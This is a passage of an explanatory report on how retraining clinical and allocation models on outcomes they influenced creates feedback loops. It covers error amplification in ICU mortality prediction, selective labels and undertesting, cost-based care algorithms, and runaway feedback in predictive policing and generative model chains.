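A high risk score can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. Intensive care is scarce and hard on patients, so when someone seems certain to die, doctors may stop trying to cure them and give palliative care, which relieves symptoms. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors believe it. The patient gets palliative care and dies, so the prediction looks correct in the hospital's records. When the hospital retrains the model, similar patients get higher risk scores, and more of them may lose treatment that would have saved them. Fybish and Susnjak call this a self-fulfilling feedback loop.

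Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After a few years of such refusals, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts a 0% chance for patients like this one. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital cannot find out because it no longer gives them the treatment.

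The relevant outcome is whether a patient would have survived with full treatment. As in Chouldechova's study of criminal defendants, the people harmed are the false positives, who here are patients wrongly predicted to die.

### How an error becomes a record

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, call this process error amplification: a model's mistakes become recorded outcomes, and the next update fits the model to them. Let y = 1 if a patient would die even with full treatment, and y = 0 if the patient would survive. The recorded label is then

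1, if y = 1

1, if y = 0, the model flags the patient, and z = 1

0, otherwise

where z is a random draw that equals 1 with probability p. So p is the chance that a false alarm becomes a recorded death. It is below 1 if doctors sometimes ignore the model, or if some patients survive although doctors followed it.

Under this rule, only false positives change the records. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the patient gets full treatment and dies anyway, so the label is still correct. Adam and colleagues leave out averted outcomes, which come from correct predictions and need different remedies.

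If b is the true death rate, the rule implies a recorded death rate of

b + (1 − b) × FPR × p

With a true rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 20% and p = 1, the recorded rate is 28%. The records contain 18 false deaths for every 10 true ones. Patients who would survive with treatment greatly outnumber those who would die anyway, so even a modest error rate among them produces many wrong labels. The patients counted as false deaths really did die, and their deaths are "false" only as evidence about what treatment could have done.

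### Repeated updates in a simulated intensive care unit

Two years earlier, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, had simulated this loop with past records of 31,269 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, where about 10% of the patients died. They let a model make predictions on a batch of records, relabelled the false positives as deaths, retrained the model and moved on to the next batch. After each update they reset the cut-off to keep the false positive rate at 0.2 on the records available for training, some of which were now mislabelled. They then tested the model on separate, unaltered records.

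With logistic regression, AUROC on the unaltered records stayed steady while the false positive rate kept rising. To see how both can happen, suppose that the model's ranking of patients never changes, that doctors follow every flag, and that the hospital resets its cut-off using only the latest records. In the first round, the model flags 20% of the patients who would survive with treatment, and all of them die. Only the other 80% are recorded as survivors. To flag 20% of that group, the hospital has to lower the cut-off, which raises the true false positive rate among the next patients to 36%. After another reset, it is 49%. The hospital still calculates a rate of 20% each time, and AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking.

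AUROC is sometimes more informative. In the 2022 simulations, it fell substantially for larger neural networks, which can fit the wrong labels closely enough to change the ranking.

Adam and colleagues also ran the simulation year by year, although the dataset's dates are only approximate because its owners altered them to protect privacy. Without feedback, a regularly updated random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and then frozen. With feedback, the frozen model did better. The hospital cannot tell from its records alone which situation it is in, so it doesn't know whether to update its model.

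Refitting on the latest year alone was one of the worst methods under feedback, although earlier research had recommended it because such a model adapted quickest when the Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008. Keeping all the records, including those from before launch, slowed the rise in false positives because correct labels offset some of the wrong ones. The 2022 paper found that frequent updates did more damage than rare ones when the model trained on a moving window of recent records, but the frequency made no significant difference when the model kept all the data.

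When simulated clinicians followed the model between 50% and 90% of the time, false positives rose more slowly than when they always followed it. Adam and colleagues also tried setting clinicians' trust in the model to one minus its latest false positive rate, so that they relied on it less as it got worse. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. The simulated clinicians judged the model on its original training data, where the random forest's false positive rate fell as its cut-off rose, so they came to trust it more. Real clinicians would have less information for judging the model, because they would mostly see recent patients, among whom the model's errors have turned into correct predictions.

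### Cut-offs, larger models and partial reliance

The 2022 paper shows that ordinary design choices affect how fast errors build up. Developers often choose the cut-off with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of deaths that the model flags. On the Boston data, that cut-off gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A stricter cut-off with a rate of 0.09 had a slightly worse F1 score at first, but models using it had a higher average AUROC after 2002.

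Adam and colleagues also compared logistic regression with neural networks of one to four hidden layers. At a starting false positive rate of 0.1, model size made no clear difference. At 0.2, logistic regression started best and deteriorated much less than the deeper networks. Without error amplification, the four-layer network overtook logistic regression once it had enough data. A hospital that tests models only on clean historical data could therefore pick the one that will deteriorate most when its errors enter the training data.

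Most runs used p = 1, meaning that doctors follow every alarm, but one comparison varied p. A model with a false positive rate of 0.2 and p = 0.5 puts about as many wrong labels into the first update as a model with a rate of 0.1 and p = 1, yet the first model deteriorated considerably less. A likely reason is that when doctors ignore half of the false alarms at random, some high-scoring patients survive, and their records contradict the wrong labels of similar patients. When doctors follow every alarm, no such counterexamples remain. Doctors who ignore some alarms may therefore protect the next model more than the number of errors they prevent would suggest.

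### Equal error rates, unequal reliance

Neither paper by Adam and colleagues compares groups, but their label rule shows how a gap between groups can arise. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would die even with full treatment. In both groups, the model correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who would survive, a false positive rate of 10%. The model is fair at launch by any of the usual measures.

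Doctors follow 40% of the false alarms in A and 80% in B, perhaps because fewer patients in B have relatives at the bedside who question the decision. Everyone who loses treatment this way dies, which adds 36 deaths in A and 72 in B.

| Measure on recorded outcomes | Both groups at launch | A after launch | B after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 10% | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 47.1% | 68.2% | 89.4% |
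| False positive rate | 10% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 14.7% | 11.6% |

A model refitted to these records would assign B a higher risk than A, although the two groups would have died at the same rate with full treatment. It could do this without data on group membership if another feature, such as postcode, carried the same information. Every measure of accuracy has improved, and has improved most for B, where the model's mistakes killed twice as many people as in A. B therefore appears to be better served even though it suffers more harm, whereas in the phone-call example the group that got more help appeared to be worse served.

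A well-meant correction can make this worse. Suppose the hospital resets each group's cut-off on the new records to bring the false positive rate back to 10% in both groups, without changing the ranking within either group. Its fairness report then shows equal false positive rates, but the true rates are 13.6% in A and 17.2% in B, because many patients who would have survived without the model's errors are recorded as deaths. (These rates match the mortality figures only because the death rate and the false positive rate both started at 10%.) If doctors go on as before, recorded mortality in the next round is 14.9% in A and 22.4% in B, which widens the gap from 3.6 to 7.5 points.

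### When harm makes a model look accurate

Harm of this kind can begin at launch, before any retraining. Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients, usually measured by AUROC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that discrimination can hold steady or even improve because the model has hurt people. In the paper, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC after launch is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the earlier treatment policy.

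Their example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues treating those who gain nothing.

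Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the change in policy, 20 more patients die, all in the group that already had the worse prognosis. This makes the two groups easier to tell apart, so AUROC rises to 0.71 even though the model's formula has not changed.

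However, a rise in AUROC is not always a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a rise means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and the earlier policy was to treat either everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment after launch | Policy before launch | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
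| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row of the table, and a new programme of follow-up calls belongs in the last. In that last row, a fall in AUROC is a good sign because the calls have reduced the risk of the patients the model ranked highest. The researchers recommend the table only for judging past launches that nobody evaluated properly, and they leave more complex models to future work. Their numerical experiments suggest that the problem can occur without extreme treatment effects, and in some settings a harmful policy raised AUROC by more than 0.1.

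Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has been useless for decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. If the model had changed anyone's outcome, its original predictions would no longer match the outcomes. So when a hospital reports stable calibration as proof of a successful launch, the model may not have improved any outcomes. With more features, stable calibration could also hide harm, because gains and losses among patients with the same score could cancel out.

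In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have exposed the problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But retraining removes this warning, because a model refitted to the new records predicts 20%, and that prediction stays correct as long as the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy from these patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that groups that received poor care in the past are especially at risk, because an accurate model predicts worse outcomes for them and doctors may then withhold effective treatment.

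### How often would doctors follow a wrong prediction?

Under full reliance, doctors would stop treating any patient the model flags, and every flagged patient would die. Adam and colleagues describe their 2020 study as a "worst-case analysis", and a hospital would surely notice if mortality jumped from 10% to 28%. Realistically, p is below 1, but how far below is an open question.

Doctors' predictions already influence which patients live. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on severe brain injury, reports that up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Several studies it cites found that doctors are much more likely to limit treatment when they expect the patient to die. Many of these patients would have died anyway, so *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the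 outcome, from operative ones, which change only how that outcome comes about. Only transformative prophecies put a wrong label in the records, but the records alone don't show which kind was involved in a given death. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, warn that AI could worsen this problem by taking in predicted outcomes as data, though they think hospitals could use it ethically under certain conditions.

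Wrong advice from a computer can sway even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was fake, however, and the researchers made its first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust.

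How often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion also overstates the model's influence, because doctors make some of the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who could not see it. The difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant.

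Hospitals also can't count on doctors to learn when to distrust a model. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into high and low sensitivity to a drug. The physicians got feedback that could have shown them the error, but struggled to learn from it. This casts doubt on the assumption, made in simulation, that clinicians trust a model less as it gets worse.

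In real care, though, doctors often do not act on a prediction. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients. Clinicians received predictions of death and prompts to talk to high-risk patients about their wishes. These conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of encounters with high-risk patients, so most encounters still did not include one. Use of cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, which may well be what the patients wanted. Stopping life support is far more serious than starting a conversation, and the rules for it vary. According to Prince and colleagues, Texas lets a doctor withdraw futile treatment after consulting an ethics committee, while Canada does not let doctors withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment unilaterally.

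Reliance is therefore probably much lower than in most of the simulations, but any difference in reliance between groups is enough to create a gap. If doctors followed 5% of false alarms in A and 10% in B, recorded mortality would be about 10.5% in A and 10.9% in B. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference by about a percentage point, so nobody reviewing a single year's figures would notice the gap. The model's mistakes would still have caused four or five deaths in A and nine in B, and the records would list each as a correct prediction.

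## Retraining when people passed over leave no record of need

A prevented readmission and a death after wrongly withheld treatment both leave an outcome in the records, even if it is misleading. Other decisions leave no outcome in the records. If a doctor does not test a patient for kidney disease, for example, the hospital may never learn whether the patient had it. Labels that exist only for people who received a certain decision, such as a test or a place in a programme, are called selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether an applicant can repay a loan only if it grants the loan.

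A bank knows that it has no repayment data for the applicants it rejected. In medicine, analysts often fill in the missing outcome. Many sepsis models define sepsis partly by laboratory results, so untested patients are labeled as not having it. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that researchers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the small fraction of patients who get tested. But the labels are then wrong for untested patients who do have sepsis.

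Missing data in a model's inputs causes a similar problem. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that ranks emergency patients for a bed, partly by their past diagnoses. If another hospital diagnosed a patient's heart failure, this hospital's records may contain no code for it, and the patient gets a lower score. Poorer patients are more likely to use several hospitals, so this error is more likely to affect them.

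### What a blank costs a group

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease. Doctors test 600 patients in A and find 90 of the cases. They test 500 in B and find 75. If analysts label every untested patient as healthy, the recorded rate of disease in each group is

true rate − (share untested × disease rate among the untested)

A: 10% − (40% × 2.5%) = 9.0%

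B: 10% − (50% × 5%) = 7.5%

The groups are equally sick, but a model fitted to these labels could put B's risk a sixth below A's. If doctors then use the scores to choose whom to test, they will test fewer patients in B and find fewer of its cases, so B's rate will be even lower in the data for the next refit. Pagan and colleagues' ML model loop works in much the same way, except that here the people passed over stay in the training data, labeled healthy, instead of dropping out of it.

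Checking fairness among the tested patients would not expose the problem. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a gap of zero among people who received the positive decision does not guarantee a gap of zero in the whole population. One common measure is the share of sick patients whom doctors chose to test. Among tested patients, that share is 100% in both groups no matter how the doctors chose, while the real figures in this example are 90% and 75%.

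### When unequal testing makes a model unfair

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use the term disparate censorship for any difference between two groups' testing rates. Such a difference may be justified if one group is sicker, so they reserve undertesting for a group that gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Undertesting can occur even when the overall testing rates are equal. If group B is sicker than group A, testing both at the same rate can mean that a patient in B has to be sicker than one in A to get a test.

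The analysis covers two kinds of ranking error. A model may separate sick patients from healthy ones less well in one group than in the other, measured as a difference in AUROC. It may also rank the sick patients of one group too low against the healthy patients of the other, measured with a cross-group version of AUROC. Whether undertesting causes either error depends on how the groups differ.

If the groups have the same mix of features, and the same features carry the same risk in each group, no gap appears between them, no matter how unequally doctors test them. Nothing in the data distinguishes the groups, so the missing diagnoses lower everyone's scores alike. If the mix of features differs, a gap can appear when doctors undertest the higher-risk group. A gap can also appear if the same features carry different risks in each group, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women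 and men, unless the doctors' testing rule follows the true pattern of risk within each group.

To check the theory, the researchers simulated patients with ten features and a disease that begins at a risk score of 5. Doctors tested everyone above 5 in one group but raised the threshold for the other group in steps, up to 7, and so missed more of its cases each time. When the stricter rule applied to the high-risk group, the difference in AUROC and the cross-group difference both grew. When it applied to the low-risk group, the difference in AUROC never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-group difference stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the results of a model trained on the true diagnoses.

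The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can rank patients well while their cases remain undiagnosed. In the most extreme of those runs, doctors missed nearly all the cases in the low-risk group, yet the performance gap stayed small. The model could still rank these patients well because the other group's diagnoses showed how the features relate to the condition.

The simulation also trains each model only once. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens diagram the full loop, in which low scores lead to fewer tests and fewer tests lead to lower scores, but they do not run it. The simulated doctors follow sharp cut-offs and the tests are never wrong, so the work shows when bias can enter the labels but does not measure how fast it would grow.

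### How unequal testing is in practice

The same paper compares testing rates in 337,630 admissions of White patients with those in 80,293 admissions of Black patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Black patients were significantly less likely to get blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays and two other kinds of test. These are raw rates, and the White patients may have been sicker.

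Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, addressed that objection by pairing emergency visits by Black and White patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and the same triage score, a nurse's rating of urgency. The matched samples contained 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 at Michigan Medicine. In Boston, matching reduced the difference in blood count testing rates from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, so most of the raw difference reflected who came in and with what problem.

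| Test, matched visits | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference in Boston | Difference in Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

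The remaining differences are small but consistent across two hospitals, and they don't all go in the same direction. Black patients got more troponin tests, so a heart attack model trained on these records might miss fewer cases among Black patients than among White ones. The blood culture gap is small in percentage points, but Black patients in Boston got 8% or 9% fewer of these tests than White patients, and doctors use them to detect serious infections. Because triage nurses may rate Black and White patients differently for the same problem, the researchers repeated the analysis without the triage score and got similar results.

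Comparing testing rates between groups cannot show which group got the right number of tests. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, studied 3,683,055 emergency encounters that ended in a discharge diagnosis of nausea or vomiting, abdominal pain, chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of getting a related test than White patients, and the researchers suggest that White patients may be getting too many. If the extra tests find nothing, Black patients who go without them have no diagnoses missing from their records, and the labels stay correct. An uneven testing rate therefore shows where a label might be biased, but confirming the bias would require testing a sample of the patients whom doctors normally leave out.

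### Cost in place of need

A label can be recorded for every patient and still miss need. Insurers record what every patient costs, which makes cost a convenient proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the developers want to know. But a patient who cannot get to a specialist generates no specialist's bill, so a model trained on cost rates that patient as healthier than they are.

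Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that uses one year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict total medical costs the following year. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. A large academic hospital used the algorithm's scores to select patients for a care management programme, which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

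The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

Yet the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. Both findings hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer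 and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination.

The study simulated how this affected enrolment by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is the study's most quoted result, but it doesn't show what a better model would achieve, because the swap ranks people by illnesses already on record, which a model has to predict. The swap also brings in only Black patients, although the score missed some sick White patients too.

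A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on the same data with different labels and looked at the top 3% of scores from each.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
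| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model was still fairly good at finding expensive patients. Doctors' judgement had raised the share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores.

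The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer was still discussing how far the rest of the industry had followed. Most hospitals that use predictive AI now check at least some of their models for bias, but the 2019 algorithm would have passed a check that compares scores with the model's own label.

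### From a bias at launch to a loop

The cost algorithm was biased from the start. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to unequal access to care in general, rather than to the programme's effect on its own data, and they did not follow the algorithm through any retraining. Their study is good evidence that a live allocation model under-served a group, but it does not provide evidence of a feedback loop.

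Retraining on cost could create a feedback loop, and its direction would depend on how the programme affects spending. Suppose two equally sick groups cost an average of $10,000 (A) and $8,200 (B) per patient without the programme, and the programme enrols 30% of A and 10% of B. If each place adds $1,000 a year to recorded costs, the averages rise to $10,300 and $8,300. The gap grows from $1,800 to $2,000, and the next model ranks A even further ahead. If each place instead saves $1,000, for example by averting readmissions, the averages fall to $9,700 and $8,100. The gap shrinks to $1,600 because a larger share of A's patients got help.

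Either outcome is plausible because, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management programmes mainly prevent the crises that lead to very expensive care but raise spending on primary care and help at home. The algorithm's inputs also include the previous year's costs, so a programme that adds appointments could raise its patients' scores the following year even without retraining.

Switching the label to the number of chronic illnesses removes much of the bias at launch, but retraining could still create a feedback loop. An illness is counted only after someone diagnoses and codes it, and patients with a dedicated nurse and extra appointments have more chances to be diagnosed. In the hospital's data, Black patients had more recorded chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), so their true burden of illness may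 have been even higher. If enrolled patients collect diagnoses faster than equally sick patients outside the programme, a model retrained on the new records would favour whichever group already has the places.

### How a 10% shortfall adds up

In the extreme case, nobody except the programme's own staff records need. Suppose that A and B have equal need and start with half of the places each. In every round, the hospital retrains its model on the latest records and divides the places in proportion to recorded need. Staff record B's need 10% less completely than A's, perhaps because they have too few interpreters. If A's share of the places is a in one round, its share in the next is

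a′ = a / [a + 0.9(1 − a)]

The ratio of A's places to B's grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each time, so after n rounds A's share is

a(n) = 1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

Now suppose instead that half of the recording comes from a source that covers everyone, whether or not they have a place. Emergency department records might be such a source. It has the same 10% shortfall for B. The rule becomes

a′ = (0.5a + 0.25) / [(0.5a + 0.25) + 0.9(0.5(1 − a) + 0.25)]

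The 0.25 terms are the independent half of the recording, split equally because need is equal. A's share stops changing when a′ = a, which gives 0.05a² + 0.425a − 0.25 = 0 and a share of about 55.2%.

| A's share of the places | Only the programme records need | Half of the recording is independent |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| After 5 rounds | 62.9% | 55.1% |
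| After 10 rounds | 74.1% | 55.2% |
| In the long run | 100% | 55.2% |

If 1,000 people in each group need help and there are 1,000 places, the programme at first leaves out half of those in need in each group. After ten rounds with no independent source, it leaves out 25.9% of them in A and 74.1% in B. The shortfall in how staff record B's need stays at 10%, but it applies again in each round, to a group that has fewer places through which anyone could notice its need.

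The independent source limits the damage because it keeps recording B's need after B has lost places, but its effect depends heavily on how much of the recording it supplies. If it supplied only a tenth, A's share would settle near 71.8%. Even an independent source with no shortfall would not restore equality while the programme's own records stayed incomplete. If such a source supplied half of the recording, A's share would still be about 52.5%.

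### The urn model of predictive policing

The clearest proof that this kind of loop can run away comes from policing. Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send officers, who then add the crimes they find to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has two regions and one officer, and each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for region A and black for region B. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching region. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

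With n for the number of balls and λ for the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

nAλA / (nAλA + nBλB)

The care example uses the same formula, with shares of places replacing balls and completeness of recording replacing crime rates. Ensign and colleagues use known results about urns to show that if the crime rate is 10% in region A and 11% in region B, the officer eventually goes only to B, with probability 1, although B has just 52.4% of the crime. They also show that if the rates are equal, the officer's time settles at a random split that depends on the starting balls and the early draws, and more data will not correct it.

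They also added crimes that residents report, which reach the records wherever the officer goes. A's long-run share of visits, x, is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

where s is A's true share of crime and κ is the combined weight of reported crime in both regions, divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights for the two kinds of record, κ is 21. B then gets 53.6% of the visits instead of 52.4%. Reports prevent the runaway but leave a small error, much as the independent source does in the care example.

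The proof describes the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. The basic urn keeps every ball, so old records slow the shift in visits. If the regions start with equal numbers of balls and random variation averages out, B's number of balls has to grow about 2,000-fold before B gets two thirds of the visits. The shift is much faster in the care example because the hospital uses only the latest records.

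Larger differences in crime also speed up the process, as does forgetting. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, California, using estimated drug use as the true crime rate and modeling forgetting by removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. The busier region should have received 56.7% of the police. When the simulation used only discovered crimes, that region came to receive all of them over 1,000 simulated days. Ensign and colleagues also fed simulated crimes into PredPol, a widely used policing program. Its allocations varied greatly from run to run and did not settle at the correct split.

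### Where medicine differs from policing

The urn model fits a care programme best when needs go unnoticed unless someone checks for them. Early kidney disease, depression and trouble with medication can all go unrecorded until a nurse or doctor asks the right question, just as a drug deal goes unrecorded if no officer is nearby. In both cases, the organisation's past choices determine where anyone looks next. But the harm falls on different people, because extra policing burdens the region with more recorded crime, while a care programme leaves the group with less recorded need without help.

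Many medical outcomes, such as the readmissions and deaths in Kaiser's data, are recorded even for people who were passed over. *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models* (Keya, Islam and colleagues, 2020) describes another system in use. Since October 2019, Maryland's health department has ranked people on a Medicaid waiting list by how soon a model predicts they will enter a nursing home. If someone waits too long and enters a nursing home, that admission is the outcome the model predicts, so there is still evidence of their need as long as the state learns of it.

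The urn model also leaves out averted outcomes, because an officer's visit in the model does not lower the crime rate. In a hospital, extra diagnoses could raise A's recorded need while averted admissions lower it, and whether it rose or fell overall would depend on which label the hospital uses.

The urn model stores only a count for each region, so it cannot use what officers find in A to estimate crime in B. A clinical model can use diagnoses from A to help score patients in B if, for example, high blood pressure carries the same risk in both groups, as in the simulations by Chang, Sjoding and Wiens. Diagnoses from A help less when B's illnesses look different from A's or when B's features also have missing values.

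In their urn model, Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate in both regions, and they warn that their remedies may fail if this is wrong. That assumption is too optimistic for medicine. The medical counterpart of a crime report is a visit that the patient starts, and people a programme has passed over may be less able to make one, or may stop coming. The loop is therefore most dangerous for conditions that cause no symptoms for years and in groups with poor access to ordinary care, because the first independent record of need may be an emergency.

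## What makes the gap grow, settle or close over many rounds

In the care example, A's share of the places stopped at 55.2% instead of 100% because of independent records. How far a loop shifts the allocation therefore depends partly on how many of the new records the model has influenced. It also depends on the size of the groups, how closely staff follow the model, how well the help works, how many places there are and how often the hospital retrains the model. Researchers have varied most of these factors in simulations, but seldom in simulations of a hospital.

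### The share of new data that comes from the model

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on how much bias a loop can add. In their setting, a developer retrains a model on a growing dataset. Each round adds m records that people labelled and k records that the latest model labelled. The researchers track one measure of bias, such as how often a model labels people in photos as women. If every new model stays within δ of its training data on that measure, its expected bias never drifts from the original by more than

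[(m + k) / m] × δ

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the training data have already drifted by b. The model's new labels then drift by up to b + δ, while people's labels don't drift. The data stop getting worse once this mixture is no more biased than the data already there, which happens at b = kδ/m. The model trained on those data can add another δ, so the limit is kδ/m + δ. This is 2δ if the model labels half of the new records and 5δ if it labels 80%. If it labels all of them, there is no limit.

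The size of δ depends on how the model assigns labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the more likely label will label them all nurses, whereas one that picks labels at random, in proportion to their probability, will label two thirds of them nurses and add no bias.

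Their experiments include a stable case and an unstable one. In the stable case, half the images showed dogs. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over some 90 rounds when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing. The unstable case used photos of activities in which 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as women, which makes δ about 20 points and pushes the limit past 100%. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of that bias came from the first model, and cutting the share of model labels reduced it by only two points.

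The limit depends on the ratio of k to m, so updating twice as often on half as many new records leaves it unchanged. This fits the simulations by Adam and colleagues, in which update frequency mattered only for models trained on recent records.

### Forty generations of models

Taori and Hashimoto keep adding correct labels, whereas in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) study what happens when each model learns mostly or entirely from the one before. They first train three models on the same real images: a generator that makes new images, a classifier that labels them and a classifier that identifies each image's group. They then build two kinds of chain. In a label chain, every classifier learns from the first generator's images but takes its labels from the previous classifier. In a full chain, they also retrain the generator each time on the previous generator's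 images, so the inputs drift as well as the labels. They test every classifier on real images set aside at the start.

The table uses the equalized odds gap, which is the larger of two differences between groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Its maximum is 1.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Label chain | Full chain: images useless by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Sort handwritten digits into low and high | Red or green digits | Accuracy fell 10–15% in 40 generations | Generation 15 |
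| ColoredSVHN | The same with house numbers | Red or green digits | Accuracy fell 10–15%; equalized odds gap rose by about 0.2 | Generation 5 |
| CelebA | Predict whether a celebrity was rated attractive | Men and others | Accuracy close to chance from the start | Generations 1–5 |
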